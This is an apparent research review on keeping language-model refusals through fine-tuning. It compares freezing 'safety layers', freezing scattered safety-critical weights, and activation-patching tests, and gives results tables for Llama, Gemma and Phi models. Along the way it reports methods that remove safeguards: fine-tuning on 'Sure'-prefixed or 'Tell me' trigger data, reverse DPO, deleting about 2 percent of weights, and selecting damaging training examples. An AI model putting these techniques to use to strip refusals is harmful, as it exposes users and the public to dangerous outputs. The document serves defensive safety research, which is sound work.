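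The boundaries of the safety layers are less certain than the tables suggest. When the scaled range in Llama-2 was extended to include layer 5, refusals dropped from 297 to 189. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution, in which adding a layer unrelated to safety reduces the share of safety weights in the scaled group. But layers 6 to 14 are amplified by the same amount whether or not layer 5 is scaled too. More likely, amplifying layer 5 distorts the vectors it passes on, so the later layers no longer detect what normally triggers a refusal. If so, layer 5 could still matter for refusal when it isn't scaled.

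The choice of α also affects how clearly an edge shows. At 1.05, neighbouring ranges differed by only a few refusals. At 1.5, Llama-3 answered a question about killing time by repeating one sentence about trying to make a smile. Li and colleagues raised or lowered α in steps of 0.05 until the refusal counts varied enough to show a peak.

Li and colleagues searched for the layer ranges using harmless requests and models that had not yet been fine-tuned. This makes the later results more convincing, because they did not pick the ranges by trying many freezes and keeping the one that worked best.

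### Fine-tuning around the frozen layers

Li and colleagues took their training data from a public collection that mixes questions about finance with general instructions. They made three sets, none of which contained malicious requests:

- Ordinary data, with 1,000 examples.
- Agreeing data, with 4,000 examples whose answers all open with "Sure, the answer is:".
- Trigger data, with 3,000 examples. In half of them the request begins with "Tell me" and the answer opens with the same words of agreement. The other half are ordinary.

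Each run made three passes through the data in batches of four, with a learning rate set separately for each model. The researchers then sent the model 520 malicious requests and counted how many it answered. This harmful rate mainly reflects how often the model refuses, so they also had GPT-4 score the content of each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful).

Before fine-tuning, the four models' harmful rates ranged from 0.77 percent for Phi-3 to 5.77 percent for Llama-3. On ordinary data, full fine-tuning raised the rate by an average of 25.53 percentage points, while fine-tuning with the safety layers frozen raised it by 3.51. The increases were 58.03 and 2.84 points on agreeing data, and about 58 and 4 points on trigger data. Freezing gave the lower rate in all 12 comparisons. The widest gap was for Phi-3 on agreeing data, where the harmful rate was 87.69 percent after full fine-tuning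 and 3.27 percent with five layers frozen.

GPT-4's scores showed the same pattern. On ordinary data, the average score rose by 0.90 with full fine-tuning and by 0.08 with the safety layers frozen. On agreeing data, it rose by 2.17 with full fine-tuning and by 0.10 with the layers frozen. The fully fine-tuned models were therefore giving more harmful content, not just leaving out refusal phrases.

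Freezing does not seem to have hurt task performance much. Li and colleagues measured this on 500 examples held out of training, using Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. Both methods averaged 0.274 on ordinary data, and the frozen models did slightly better on agreeing data, at 0.300 compared with 0.276.

General ability was also similar. MMLU scores differed by at most 1.2 points between the two methods, except on Llama-2 after agreeing data, where the frozen model scored 42.7 and the fully fine-tuned one 37.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the quality of answers, the differences were half a point or less. The objection to Guo and colleagues' comparison, that full fine-tuning had also damaged general knowledge, is therefore much weaker here.

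The two runs may still have differed in how well they learned the task. Both started from the same model, so equal final Rouge-L scores mean equal gains on that measure. But Li and colleagues give no Rouge-L score for the models before training, and if the gain was small, the test could easily miss a difference in how much the two runs learned. Rouge-L also compares whole answers, so it is an imprecise check of whether the frozen models learned to open with "Sure, the answer is:" as reliably as the others did.

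Training Llama-3 on the agreeing data with layers 6 to 12 frozen raised its harmful rate only from 5.77 to 6.15 percent. This was the most surprising result, because the data included 4,000 examples that taught the model to begin with "Sure", and 25 layers were still trainable, including all of the last 19. One might expect the last few layers to learn that opening for every request, harmful or not.

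A possible explanation is that the training data contained no examples of agreeing to a harmful request. If the frozen layers still separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, the later layers can learn to answer ordinary requests with "Sure" without changing their response to harmful ones. Full fine-tuning may change the middle layers in ways that blur this separation, so that the model starts answering harmful requests with "Sure" too. Li and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the gap again after fine-tuning, but they did not. If the explanation is right, freezing should protect much less when the training data includes compliant answers to harmful requests, because the later layers can then learn to comply even when the frozen layers still distinguish those requests from ordinary ones.

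### Adding harmful examples

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Phi-3 on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 50, 100 or 200 harmful ones, this time at a much lower learning rate. They also tested Lisa, a defence that limits how far the model drifts during fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful examples | Full fine-tuning | Lisa | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50 | 26.0% | 20.7% | 7.9% |
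| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 53.7% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 200 | 93.5% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 59.4% | 41.9% | 8.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 90.7% | 61.3% | 23.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 98.8% | 87.4% | 78.8% |

Freezing gave the lowest harmful rate in every row, but the protection weakened quickly as harmful examples were added. Llama-2 with its safety layers frozen was about as harmful after 100 harmful examples as the fully fine-tuned model was after 50. With 200 harmful examples, one in six of the total, the frozen Llama-2 answered 68.3 percent of malicious requests. That is lower than the 93.5 percent after full fine-tuning, but still too high for a developer to call the model safe.

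These runs also lack task scores, so we can't rule out that some of the benefit comes from the model learning the task more slowly. If so, that part of the benefit is only a delay in the weakening of refusals, and further training could erase it.

Freezing the safety layers also helped against reverse DPO, a more deliberate attack that trains a model to prefer harmful answers over refusals. After the attack, the four models had harmful rates of 26.5 to 41.6 percent when every weight could change, and 10.8 to 16.4 percent when the safety layers were frozen.

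Li and colleagues intended the method for milder conditions than these. They describe its users as developers who fine-tune an open model on ordinary data and want to keep its refusals, and companies that let customers fine-tune their models but first filter out openly malicious examples. In their description, an attacker using such a service does not know which layers are frozen and cannot change the weights directly.

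### Freezing other layers instead

If freezing works only because it leaves fewer weights to train, freezing any group of layers should work. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing either all the layers before the safety layers or all those after them, and training the rest. The table shows the harmful rate after each run.

| Model | Data | None frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
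|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 44.42% | 9.62% | 59.42% | 37.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | Agreeing | 42.69% | 6.15% | 65.77% | 33.65% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 10.58% | 2.88% | 33.65% | 13.65% |
| Llama-2-7B | Agreeing | 58.85% | 6.73% | 70.96% | 50.58% |
| gemma-2b | Ordinary | 18.27% | 5.58% | 19.42% | 19.81% |
| gemma-2b | Agreeing | 54.04% | 6.35% | 57.88% | 44.42% |
| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary | 40.00% | 7.12% | 34.04% | 35.12% |
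| Phi-3-mini | Agreeing | 87.69% | 3.27% | 65.58% | 58.65% |

The last two columns contain 16 results from freezing the wrong layers. In 8 of them, the model became more harmful than it did under full fine-tuning, which freezes no layers. Six of the eight come from freezing the earlier layers. For example, Llama-3 trained on ordinary data reached a harmfulness rate of 59.42 percent with layers 0 to 5 frozen, compared with 44.42 percent with nothing frozen. The same freeze raised Llama-2's rate from 10.58 to 33.65 percent.

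Four of the eight results, those from freezing the earlier layers of the Llama models, exceed full fine-tuning by 12 to 23 points. The other four exceed it by less than 4 points, and the smallest difference is about six replies out of 520. Li and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no spread across random seeds, so these smaller differences may be noise.

Freezing the earlier layers may make things worse by pushing more of the change into the sensitive middle layers, if the earlier layers contribute little to refusal. The toy network with two blocks suggests this explanation, since freezing its insensitive block more than tripled the damage. Slow learning cannot be the reason, because a model that learned less should lose fewer refusals. Lee and colleagues found that the layers they left trainable moved further when they froze the others, though they trained on harmful data.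 Li and colleagues did not report how far each layer moved, so this explanation remains a guess.

The frozen groups differ in size, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. In Llama-3, the safety range has 7 layers, the earlier group 6 and the later group 19. The counts are 9, 6 and 17 for Llama-2, and 5, 11 and 16 for Phi-3. But most of these differences count against the idea that the number of trainable weights is what matters. Freezing the 19 later layers of Llama-3 leaves far fewer weights to train than freezing the 7 in the safety range, yet the harmful rate on ordinary data was 37.31 percent with the later layers frozen and 9.62 percent with the safety range frozen. On Phi-3, both control groups were more than twice as large as the safety range but protected much less.

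Only gemma-2b allows a matched comparison, because its 18 layers divide into three groups of six, so freezing any group excludes the same number of weights from training. After training on agreeing data, the harmful rate was 6.35 percent with the middle six layers frozen, 57.88 percent with the first six frozen and 44.42 percent with the last six frozen. After training on ordinary data, the rates were 5.58, 19.42 and 19.81 percent, in the same order. For this model and these kinds of data, the position of the frozen layers made the difference in harmful rate.

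Li and colleagues also tried freezing only part of each safety range, which preserved some refusals but fewer than freezing the whole range. Freezing the same proportion of scattered neurons, which an earlier method had identified as safety-critical, left harmful rates close to those of full fine-tuning.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from training on harmful data. When Lee and colleagues trained the same four models on only 100 examples, all harmful, freezing the published ranges did not protect refusals measurably better than a matched freeze. Li and colleagues tested their control freezes only with ordinary and agreeing data, so their finding about layer position applies to training without harmful requests.

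### Other searches for refusal

Two later studies looked for the parts of a network responsible for refusal, but did so without freezing layers. Their results partly match the layer ranges that Li and colleagues found.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a model with safety training into a matching model without it, then counted how many refusals transferred. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the 28-layer reasoning model it was made from, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, usually 30 from each of three benchmarks.

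Copying the feed-forward (MLP) matrices produced most of the refusals. When all of them were copied into the RealSafe pair's unaligned model, it refused 19, 17 and 27 prompts out of 30 on the three benchmarks, compared with 5, 2 and 10 when all the attention matrices were copied. In the Llama pair, the counts were 21, 4 and 17 for feed-forward matrices and 5, 0 and 0 for attention matrices. Part of the difference may be due to the number of weights copied, since feed-forward matrices hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B and a larger share in these newer models. Li and colleagues froze both kinds of matrix together, so their experiment cannot show which kind needed protecting.

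Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights into the unaligned model in blocks of four layers. At each step they added the block that produced the most refusals, until they had copied every block. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark. This block lies within the ranges that Li and colleagues found for both Llama models and gemma-2b, and overlaps the Phi-3 range at layer 11.

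This agreement rests partly on small counts and tie-breaks. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. On one benchmark, no single block produced any refusals in that pair, and in the RealSafe pair five blocks tied at three each. Zong and colleagues broke these ties by counting other kinds of safe answer, so two of the six first places did not depend on refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were the best single block, but in a larger test on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful requests, they produced only 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23 and 61 for all the feed-forward weights together.

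Blocks also interfered with each other. In five of the six searches, adding another block from the safety-trained model at some point reduced the number of refusals. In the larger test, copying six blocks gave 64 refusals and copying all seven gave 61. Copying more safety-trained weights also increased refusals of harmless requests, to 33 out of 100 when Zong and colleagues copied all the feed-forward weights. These results make it hard to treat refusal as stored in one place, with the rest of the network only passing it along.

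The half of the network that transferred more refusals differed between the two model pairs. In the Llama pair, copying the whole first half produced 30 refusals out of 90 requests over the three benchmarks, while copying the second half produced 2. Similarly, when Li and colleagues had earlier copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the pretrained Llama-3-8B, the resulting model gave more detailed and coherent answers to malicious questions but showed no tendency to refuse them. In the RealSafe pair, however, the second half transferred more refusals than the first, 44 compared with 24 in the larger test. Copying and freezing could identify different weights even within one model, because copying tests which weights are enough to bring refusals to a model that lacks them, while freezing tests which weights a safety-trained model must keep.

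In the other study, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the examples in an ordinary training set that weaken refusals most, so that developers could remove them. They first needed a layer whose vectors reveal which examples do this, and borrowed the scaling method to find one. They strengthened and weakened one layer at a time by 10 or 20 percent, counted refusals on 110 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, and chose the layer where the count changed most relative to the size of the scaling.

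The most sensitive layer in both Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 was layer 13, just above the range of 6 to 12 that Li and colleagues had found for Llama-3. But the search began at layer 11, on the grounds that earlier layers do not encode safety information, so it could not have selected layers 6 to 10. For Phi-3-mini, the search covered the whole published range of 11 to 15 but selected layer 21. The most sensitive layers in other models were 16 in Mistral-7B, 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2. Some of the disagreement on Phi-3-mini may arise because scaling one layer is a different test from scaling a group.

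Layer 13 did prove useful for choosing data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* ranked the examples in Alpaca by whether their vectors at a given layer looked more like harmful answers or more like refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 with LoRA on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples, those chosen using layer 13 did more damage than those chosen using any other layer they tried. With Llama-3.1, the top 1,000 examples raised the harmful rate on the HarmBench benchmark from 3.5 to 39.0 percent, while 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5 percent. The lowest-ranked 1,000 reduced it to zero. The damaging examples contained no harmful requests, but tended to have long answers written as lists.

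This is good evidence that the vectors at layer 13 contain information about how training data will affect refusals. It does not show that freezing layer 13 would protect refusals, because earlier layers may have produced that information.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a third method, removing layers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and measuring how much safety the model lost. According to Li and colleagues, the "safety layers" that Zhao's team identified differ entirely from layers 6 to 14. The location therefore depends on whether researchers scale, copy or remove the weights, so a developer who wants to freeze the right layers of a new model would have to test the chosen range by fine-tuning the model with those layers frozen.

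## Freezing scattered safety-critical neurons

Freezing a whole layer also freezes many weights that have little to do with refusal. A more selective method would freeze only the individual weights that refusals depend on and train the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, before Li and colleagues froze whole layers. Wei and Huang's team found a small set of weights necessary for refusals, but freezing even a large set of important weights did little to protect refusals.

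Wei and colleagues call a single weight a "neuron", although the word usually means a unit that combines many weights. Their safety-critical neurons are scattered through every weight matrix of the network.

### Finding the weights

The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. For each weight w, Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's loss on a set of example answers would change if they set the weight to zero. They used the SNIP score, which comes from research on shrinking networks:

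score = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the loss on one example, and ∂L/∂w is its gradient with respect to the weight w. Setting w to zero changes the weight by its full value, so the product of w and ∂L/∂w approximates how much deleting it would change the loss.

Wei and colleagues gave every weight a safety score and a utility score. They computed the safety score from harmful requests paired with refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written, and the utility score from ordinary instructions and answers in Alpaca. In each row of each matrix, they took the top q percent of weights by safety score and discarded any that were also in the top p percent by utility score. With p and q both set to 5, this left 2.41 percent of the weights, so about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights.

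The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six question-answering tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests have two possible answers and the other three usually have four. The deletion had broken the model altogether, so the loss of refusals is little evidence of which weights refusal depends on.

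### Deleting them

Deleting the 2.41 percent of the weights that remained after the subtraction had a more specific effect. Wei and colleagues tested the model on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from zero before the deletion to 92 percent after it. Accuracy fell to 0.51, which removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. On the 13-billion-parameter model, deleting 1.72 percent of the weights raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase to 96 percent.

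Smaller deletions left ordinary refusals mostly intact but made the model easier to attack. With 0.86 percent of its weights removed, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse only 6 percent of plain requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58. It failed to refuse 97 percent of requests when Wei and colleagues added a string of text optimised to provoke an answer.

They got a cleaner separation by removing directions from each matrix's output. They looked for directions that were important when the model refused and at right angles to those important for ordinary answers. Removing at most 6 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase to 71 percent and left accuracy at 0.59. But they could not easily freeze a direction during training, so their fine-tuning experiment froze only individual weights.

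### Freezing them during fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered without a refusal phrase.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
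| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 100 training examples, freezing nearly half of the model's weights made no difference, and freezing two thirds prevented only five failures out of 100. Freezing helped noticeably only with 10 examples, but the cause is uncertain because the experiment had no control that froze the same number of randomly chosen weights. Leaving fewer weights to train may simply have slowed the learning.

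The frozen sets were much larger than the safety-critical set from the deletion experiment. The percentages in the table correspond to freezing 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the weights in the layers' matrices, which make up about 96 percent of the model. The deleted weights came from at most the top 8 percent by safety score, so even the smallest freeze should have covered them. The freeze therefore failed for some reason other than missing the weights whose deletion had stopped the refusals.

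The training data are less certain. Wei and colleagues state that the examples came from Alpaca, which would make this benign fine-tuning, but the model lost unusually many refusals for ordinary data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary data, it answered only about one in ten harmful requests. Wei and colleagues' figures look more like those Qi and colleagues reported for 10, 50 and 100 explicitly harmful examples. Training that damaged the model could also explain the figures, since Guo and colleagues saw severe damage in another model after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Wei and colleagues give no accuracy scores for the fine-tuned models, so some of the responses counted as non-refusals could be gibberish.

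### The same freeze on four models

Li and colleagues repeated the neuron freeze using data with no harmful requests. In each of their four models, they froze the same share of weights as in their layer freeze, but used Wei and colleagues' method to select scattered weights. Judging by the number of layers, that share ranges from about 16 percent for Phi-3 to 33 percent for gemma-2b. Each cell gives the harmful rate after full fine-tuning, then the rate with the neurons frozen.

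| Model | Ordinary data | Agreeing data | Trigger data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.42% / 43.65% | 42.69% / 41.92% | 52.50% / 51.15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.58% / 12.69% | 58.85% / 58.07% | 60.58% / 59.42% |
| gemma-2b | 18.27% / 17.69% | 54.04% / 54.81% | 48.08% / 49.04% |
| Phi-3-mini | 40.00% / 38.46% | 87.69% / 81.35% | 80.96% / 76.73% |

Freezing the neurons lowered the harmful rate by an average of only 1.1 points compared with full fine-tuning, and in three of the 12 cases the rate was higher. For Llama-3 on ordinary data, the difference was four replies out of 520. The largest reduction was 6.3 points, for Phi-3 on agreeing data, and that model still answered four in five harmful requests. GPT-4's ratings of the replies also barely changed, so the result does not depend on counting refusal phrases.

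These runs are much stronger evidence for the negative result because they cover four models and thousands of training examples, and the models that lost their refusals kept their general ability. On Llama-3, for example, the MMLU score after training on ordinary data was 64.9 with full fine-tuning and 65.1 with the neurons frozen. Freezing whole middle layers protected refusals under the same training settings, so the settings were not too harsh for freezing to work.

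Li and colleagues suggest that neuron freezing fails because the chosen weights are scattered and may include some that matter more for general language understanding than for safety. The second reason is less convincing because, although freezing unrelated weights would add no protection, the safety-critical weights frozen with them would still be protected.

The scattering of the frozen weights probably matters more. Each output of a weight matrix is the sum of one row's weights, each multiplied by its input. Wei and colleagues rank weights separately within each row, so freezing 10 percent fixes about 410 of the 4,096 weights in a typical attention row. Fine-tuning can still change every output of every matrix through the remaining 3,690 or so weights in each row. If a whole layer is frozen, it still computes the same output from a given input, so fine-tuning can change its output only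 by changing its input.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when a weight they depend on is frozen. Suppose a simplified model has three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which start at 3, 0 and −1, and it refuses whenever their sum is above zero.

| Change | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Refuses |
| Delete w₁ | −1 | Answers |
| Freeze w₁, move w₂ to −3 | −1 | Answers |

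Deleting the first weight makes the original model answer, so that weight is necessary for refusal. But keeping it at 3 isn't sufficient to preserve refusal, because training can cancel its effect by changing another weight. A deletion experiment tests whether a weight is necessary while the other weights stay the same, and fine-tuning changes those other weights.

The example also shows a problem with using SNIP to choose which weights to freeze. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight's current size, so the second weight, which starts at zero, gets the lowest possible score even though changing it ended the refusals. To a first approximation, the damage from fine-tuning depends on the gradient times the distance the weight moves, and a weight that is tiny at the start can move a long way. A ranking meant for freezing would also have to estimate how far each weight will move. Wanda, the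 other score that Wei and colleagues tried for finding safety-critical weights, also multiplies by the weight's current size.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They take the idea from research on GPT-2, an early language model. In that research, training GPT-2 against toxic text taught it to bypass the parts that produce such text but left its ability to produce it intact. If safety training only adds a bypass like this, further training could add another.

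The experiment doesn't establish that a new pathway formed. Trainable weights in the same rows could have cancelled the frozen ones, as in the example. Changes in earlier layers could also have altered the vectors that reach the frozen weights, leaving the old mechanism intact but without the signal that triggers it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare the internal vectors before and after training, or undo the changes in one part of the network at a time and see whether refusals return.

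### A report that freezing works

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reaches the opposite conclusion. It proposes that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which amounts to sorting requests into two classes. A choice this simple might depend on only a few components. The paper divides a model's components into four kinds:

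- Safety-critical units, which matter for refusing harmful requests.
- Utility-critical units, which matter for ordinary tasks.
- Complex units, which matter for both.
- Redundant units, which matter little for either.

The paper reports that freezing about 7.5 percent of the components during fine-tuning let models keep their safety while they adapted to new tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training easily finds other ways to weaken safety, because most of the network, including the redundant units, would still be trainable.

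The number of frozen weights cannot explain the disagreement by itself. Wei and colleagues froze 9.6 percent of the weights with no visible effect, and Li and colleagues froze two to four times the share frozen in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. If the conflict is real, it must come from which units the researchers froze or how they trained and tested the models.

The choice of units is a plausible cause. Wei and colleagues separated safety from utility when they deleted weights, but they chose which weights to freeze by the safety ranking alone, so the frozen set included weights that serve both purposes. The size of a unit could matter even more. If a frozen unit includes every weight that feeds one output, fine-tuning can't offset those weights by changing others in the same row, though it can still do so by changing earlier layers. Freezing such units would fall between freezing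 scattered weights and freezing whole layers.

Training intensity could also matter. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, freezing reduced the damage after 10 examples but hardly at all after 50, and Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers protected refusals better after milder training. The same freeze could therefore appear to work if the learning rate is low or the dataset is small. Li and colleagues trained on ordinary data with smaller batches than Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and with learning rates at least twice as high (1 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴).

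The safety measure is a less likely cause, because the neuron freeze failed on both of Li and colleagues' safety scores.

Li and colleagues tested some of these differences by repeating the experiment with different models, data and a different measure, but they chose weights the same way Wei and colleagues had. A direct test would compare versions of the same model, each with either one paper's units or a random set of the same size frozen. It would train every version on the same examples to the same task score, at several learning rates. Neither group ran this comparison, so the choice of units and the intensity of training both remain possible explanations.

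### Other ways to use safety neurons

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SPA, a more recent method that protects safety-critical weights from disruption during instruction tuning. The paper reports that models trained with SPA lost no more than 1 percent of their safety after 1,000 training iterations on different tasks. This supports selective protection, but how strongly depends on how much safety the same models lose without SPA. Taraghi and colleagues found that some ordinary fine-tuning with adapters does little damage to safety even without such protection.

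The same paper also trains safety-critical weights to make unaligned models safer. Updating 1 percent of the weights for 100 iterations cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. *NeST* (2026) similarly freezes the original model and trains only corrections to selected safety neurons in the feed-forward modules. Its training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

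Success with this kind of training would show that changing a few weights is enough to add refusals while the rest of the network stays fixed, but not that freezing those weights would preserve refusals while the rest changes. *NeST* offers a practical alternative to freezing, because it stores the list of safety neurons separately and developers can use the list to strengthen models after fine-tuning.

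*RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the model's internal vectors instead of individual weights. It reports that standard fine-tuning shifts and distorts the patterns in these vectors that produce refusals, and that task updates increasingly interfere with them. Its training method is designed to preserve those patterns, and the paper reports attack success rates close to those of the original aligned models, with competitive performance on the new tasks. If distorted vectors weaken refusals, that helps explain why neuron freezing failed, since a frozen weight keeps its value but its inputs can still change.

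## A 2026 test that froze equal numbers of layers in different places

In their control freezes, Li and colleagues could compare groups of equal size in only one of four models, and none of the control runs included harmful requests. Lee and colleagues addressed both gaps. They ran harmful fine-tuning with layers frozen at one end of the network, then compared the result with freezing the same number of layers at the other end. They ran every comparison with three random seeds, so the ranges below show the lowest and highest of three results.

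Most runs used LoRA, adding corrections only to the unfrozen layers, and covered six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (another chat model built on the same pretrained network), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. A smaller group of runs used full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues left out Mistral-7B because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall far.

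### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by measuring where harmful fine-tuning had damaged the model. Using a method called activation patching, they gave the same harmful request to the original model and the fine-tuned one, then replaced the fine-tuned model's internal vectors at one layer with the original model's. The remaining fine-tuned layers then finished the computation. They did this for the whole prompt and for each new token of the reply.

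If the patched model refuses, the layers above the patch can still turn the original model's vectors into a refusal, even though fine-tuning has changed those layers too. A patch at the last layer supplies the original model's finished computation, so the resulting refusal rate is the highest that patching can restore. Lee and colleagues defined the recovery depth as the first measured layer where patching restores at least half of that rate.

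In Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. The refusal rate was 0 to 5 percent with a patch at layer 12 and 77 to 91 percent with a patch at layer 15. The recovery depth was layer 15 for all three seeds, whether the threshold was a quarter, a half or three quarters.

Patched-in vectors might also cause refusals simply by disrupting the harmful reply. To test this, Lee and colleagues patched in the original model's vectors from a different request at the same layers. The table shows the resulting refusal rates in Llama-3.1-8B.

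| Source of the copied vectors | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful request | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless request | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Vectors from a harmless request restored almost no refusals at any depth, which rules out simple disruption as the cause of the restored refusals. Vectors from a different harmful request worked about half as well as the matching ones at layers 18 and 23, and equally well by layer 27. By then the vectors seem to encode a decision to refuse that no longer depends much on the particular request.

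The recovery depth differed between models. After 100 harmful examples it was about halfway up the network in four of them, about two thirds of the way up in Qwen and four fifths in Yi. It also rose with the amount of harmful data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was layer 12 after five examples and layer 17 after 100. (The models that gave layer 15 came from a separate set of training runs.)

This measurement suggests a defence. If the upper layers can still refuse when they receive the original model's vectors, a developer could freeze every layer up to the recovery depth. The first unfrozen layer would then receive the same vectors as before fine-tuning.

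### Freezing every layer up to that depth

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by freezing layers 0 to 17, which covers both estimates of the recovery depth. For comparison, they froze the same number of layers at the other end, 14 to 31. Each run left 14 layers open to training, and layers 14 to 17 were frozen in both. The table shows results from full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Its last column compares how far the average open matrix moved with how far it moved when every layer was open.

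| Run | Refusal rate | Replies judged unsafe | Training loss | Movement per open matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92–96% | 4–5% | – | – |
| All layers open | 0% | 96–98% | 0.13–0.17 | 1.00 |
| Layers 0–17 frozen | 0–1% | 67–85% | 0.14–0.16 | 1.09–1.25 |
| Layers 14–31 frozen | 0–1% | 96–98% | 0.39–0.42 | 1.14–1.28 |

Updating every weight removed all of the refusals, but updating fewer than half of the layers, at either end of the network, removed practically all of them too. In this setting, updating only some of the layers gave no advantage on the refusal rate.

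The LoRA runs had the same outcome on all six models. Lee and colleagues froze each model up to its own recovery depth, from 16 of 32 layers in Tulu to 40 of 48 in Yi. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates fell from at least 91 percent to between 0 and 3 percent.

The failure shows a limit of activation patching. A patch is applied to a finished model, whose upper layers were trained while the lower ones were also changing. It can show that those upper layers still refuse when given good vectors, but not what they would have become if they had been the only layers trained.

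Research on factual knowledge had already found a similar gap. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly restoring a layer's vectors brought back a fact with how well editing that layer's weights changed the fact. Once they accounted for which layer they were editing, the effect of restoring the vectors explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked.

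### The published ranges under harmful data

The freeze that Li and colleagues proposed does not start at layer 0, so Lee and colleagues also froze the published safety layers of the four models Li and colleagues had studied. They again used full fine-tuning and 100 harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally large group of layers higher in the network. The table shows the refusal rates.

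| Model | Safety layers | Before | All layers open | Safety layers frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the safety layers did not clearly beat the matched freeze on any model, and on Llama-2 the matched freeze preserved slightly more refusals. The safety-layer freeze had its best result on Gemma, but even there the matched freeze did better on one of the three seeds. The judge also rated somewhat fewer of Gemma's replies unsafe with the safety layers frozen, at 66 to 80 percent, compared with 78 to 97 percent under the matched freeze and 85 to 95 percent with no layers frozen.

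These results show that freezing the published ranges does not preserve refusals after training on this much harmful data. They are much weaker evidence that the position of the frozen layers is irrelevant, because nearly every run ended close to zero. Training strong enough to remove refusals from every version of a model hides any real difference between two freezes. Milder training would have been a more sensitive test, but Lee and colleagues used fewer harmful examples only with their own freezes.

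### How the open layers compensated

In the full fine-tuning runs, the trainable matrices moved further when other layers were frozen, but the whole update was still shorter because more than half of the layers did not move. If the trainable matrices moved by similar amounts, the update with layers 0 to 17 frozen was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 times as long as the update from full fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues measured the same trade-off directly in LoRA runs that froze progressively more layers. With only four layers trainable, the whole update was 0.55 times as long as in the unrestricted run, but the average movement per trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large, and refusals still disappeared.

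Remeasuring the recovery depth shows that the contents of the update also changed. The table gives the layer at which patching restored refusals in Llama-3.1-8B for each of the three seeds in these LoRA runs.

| Frozen layers | Recovery depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
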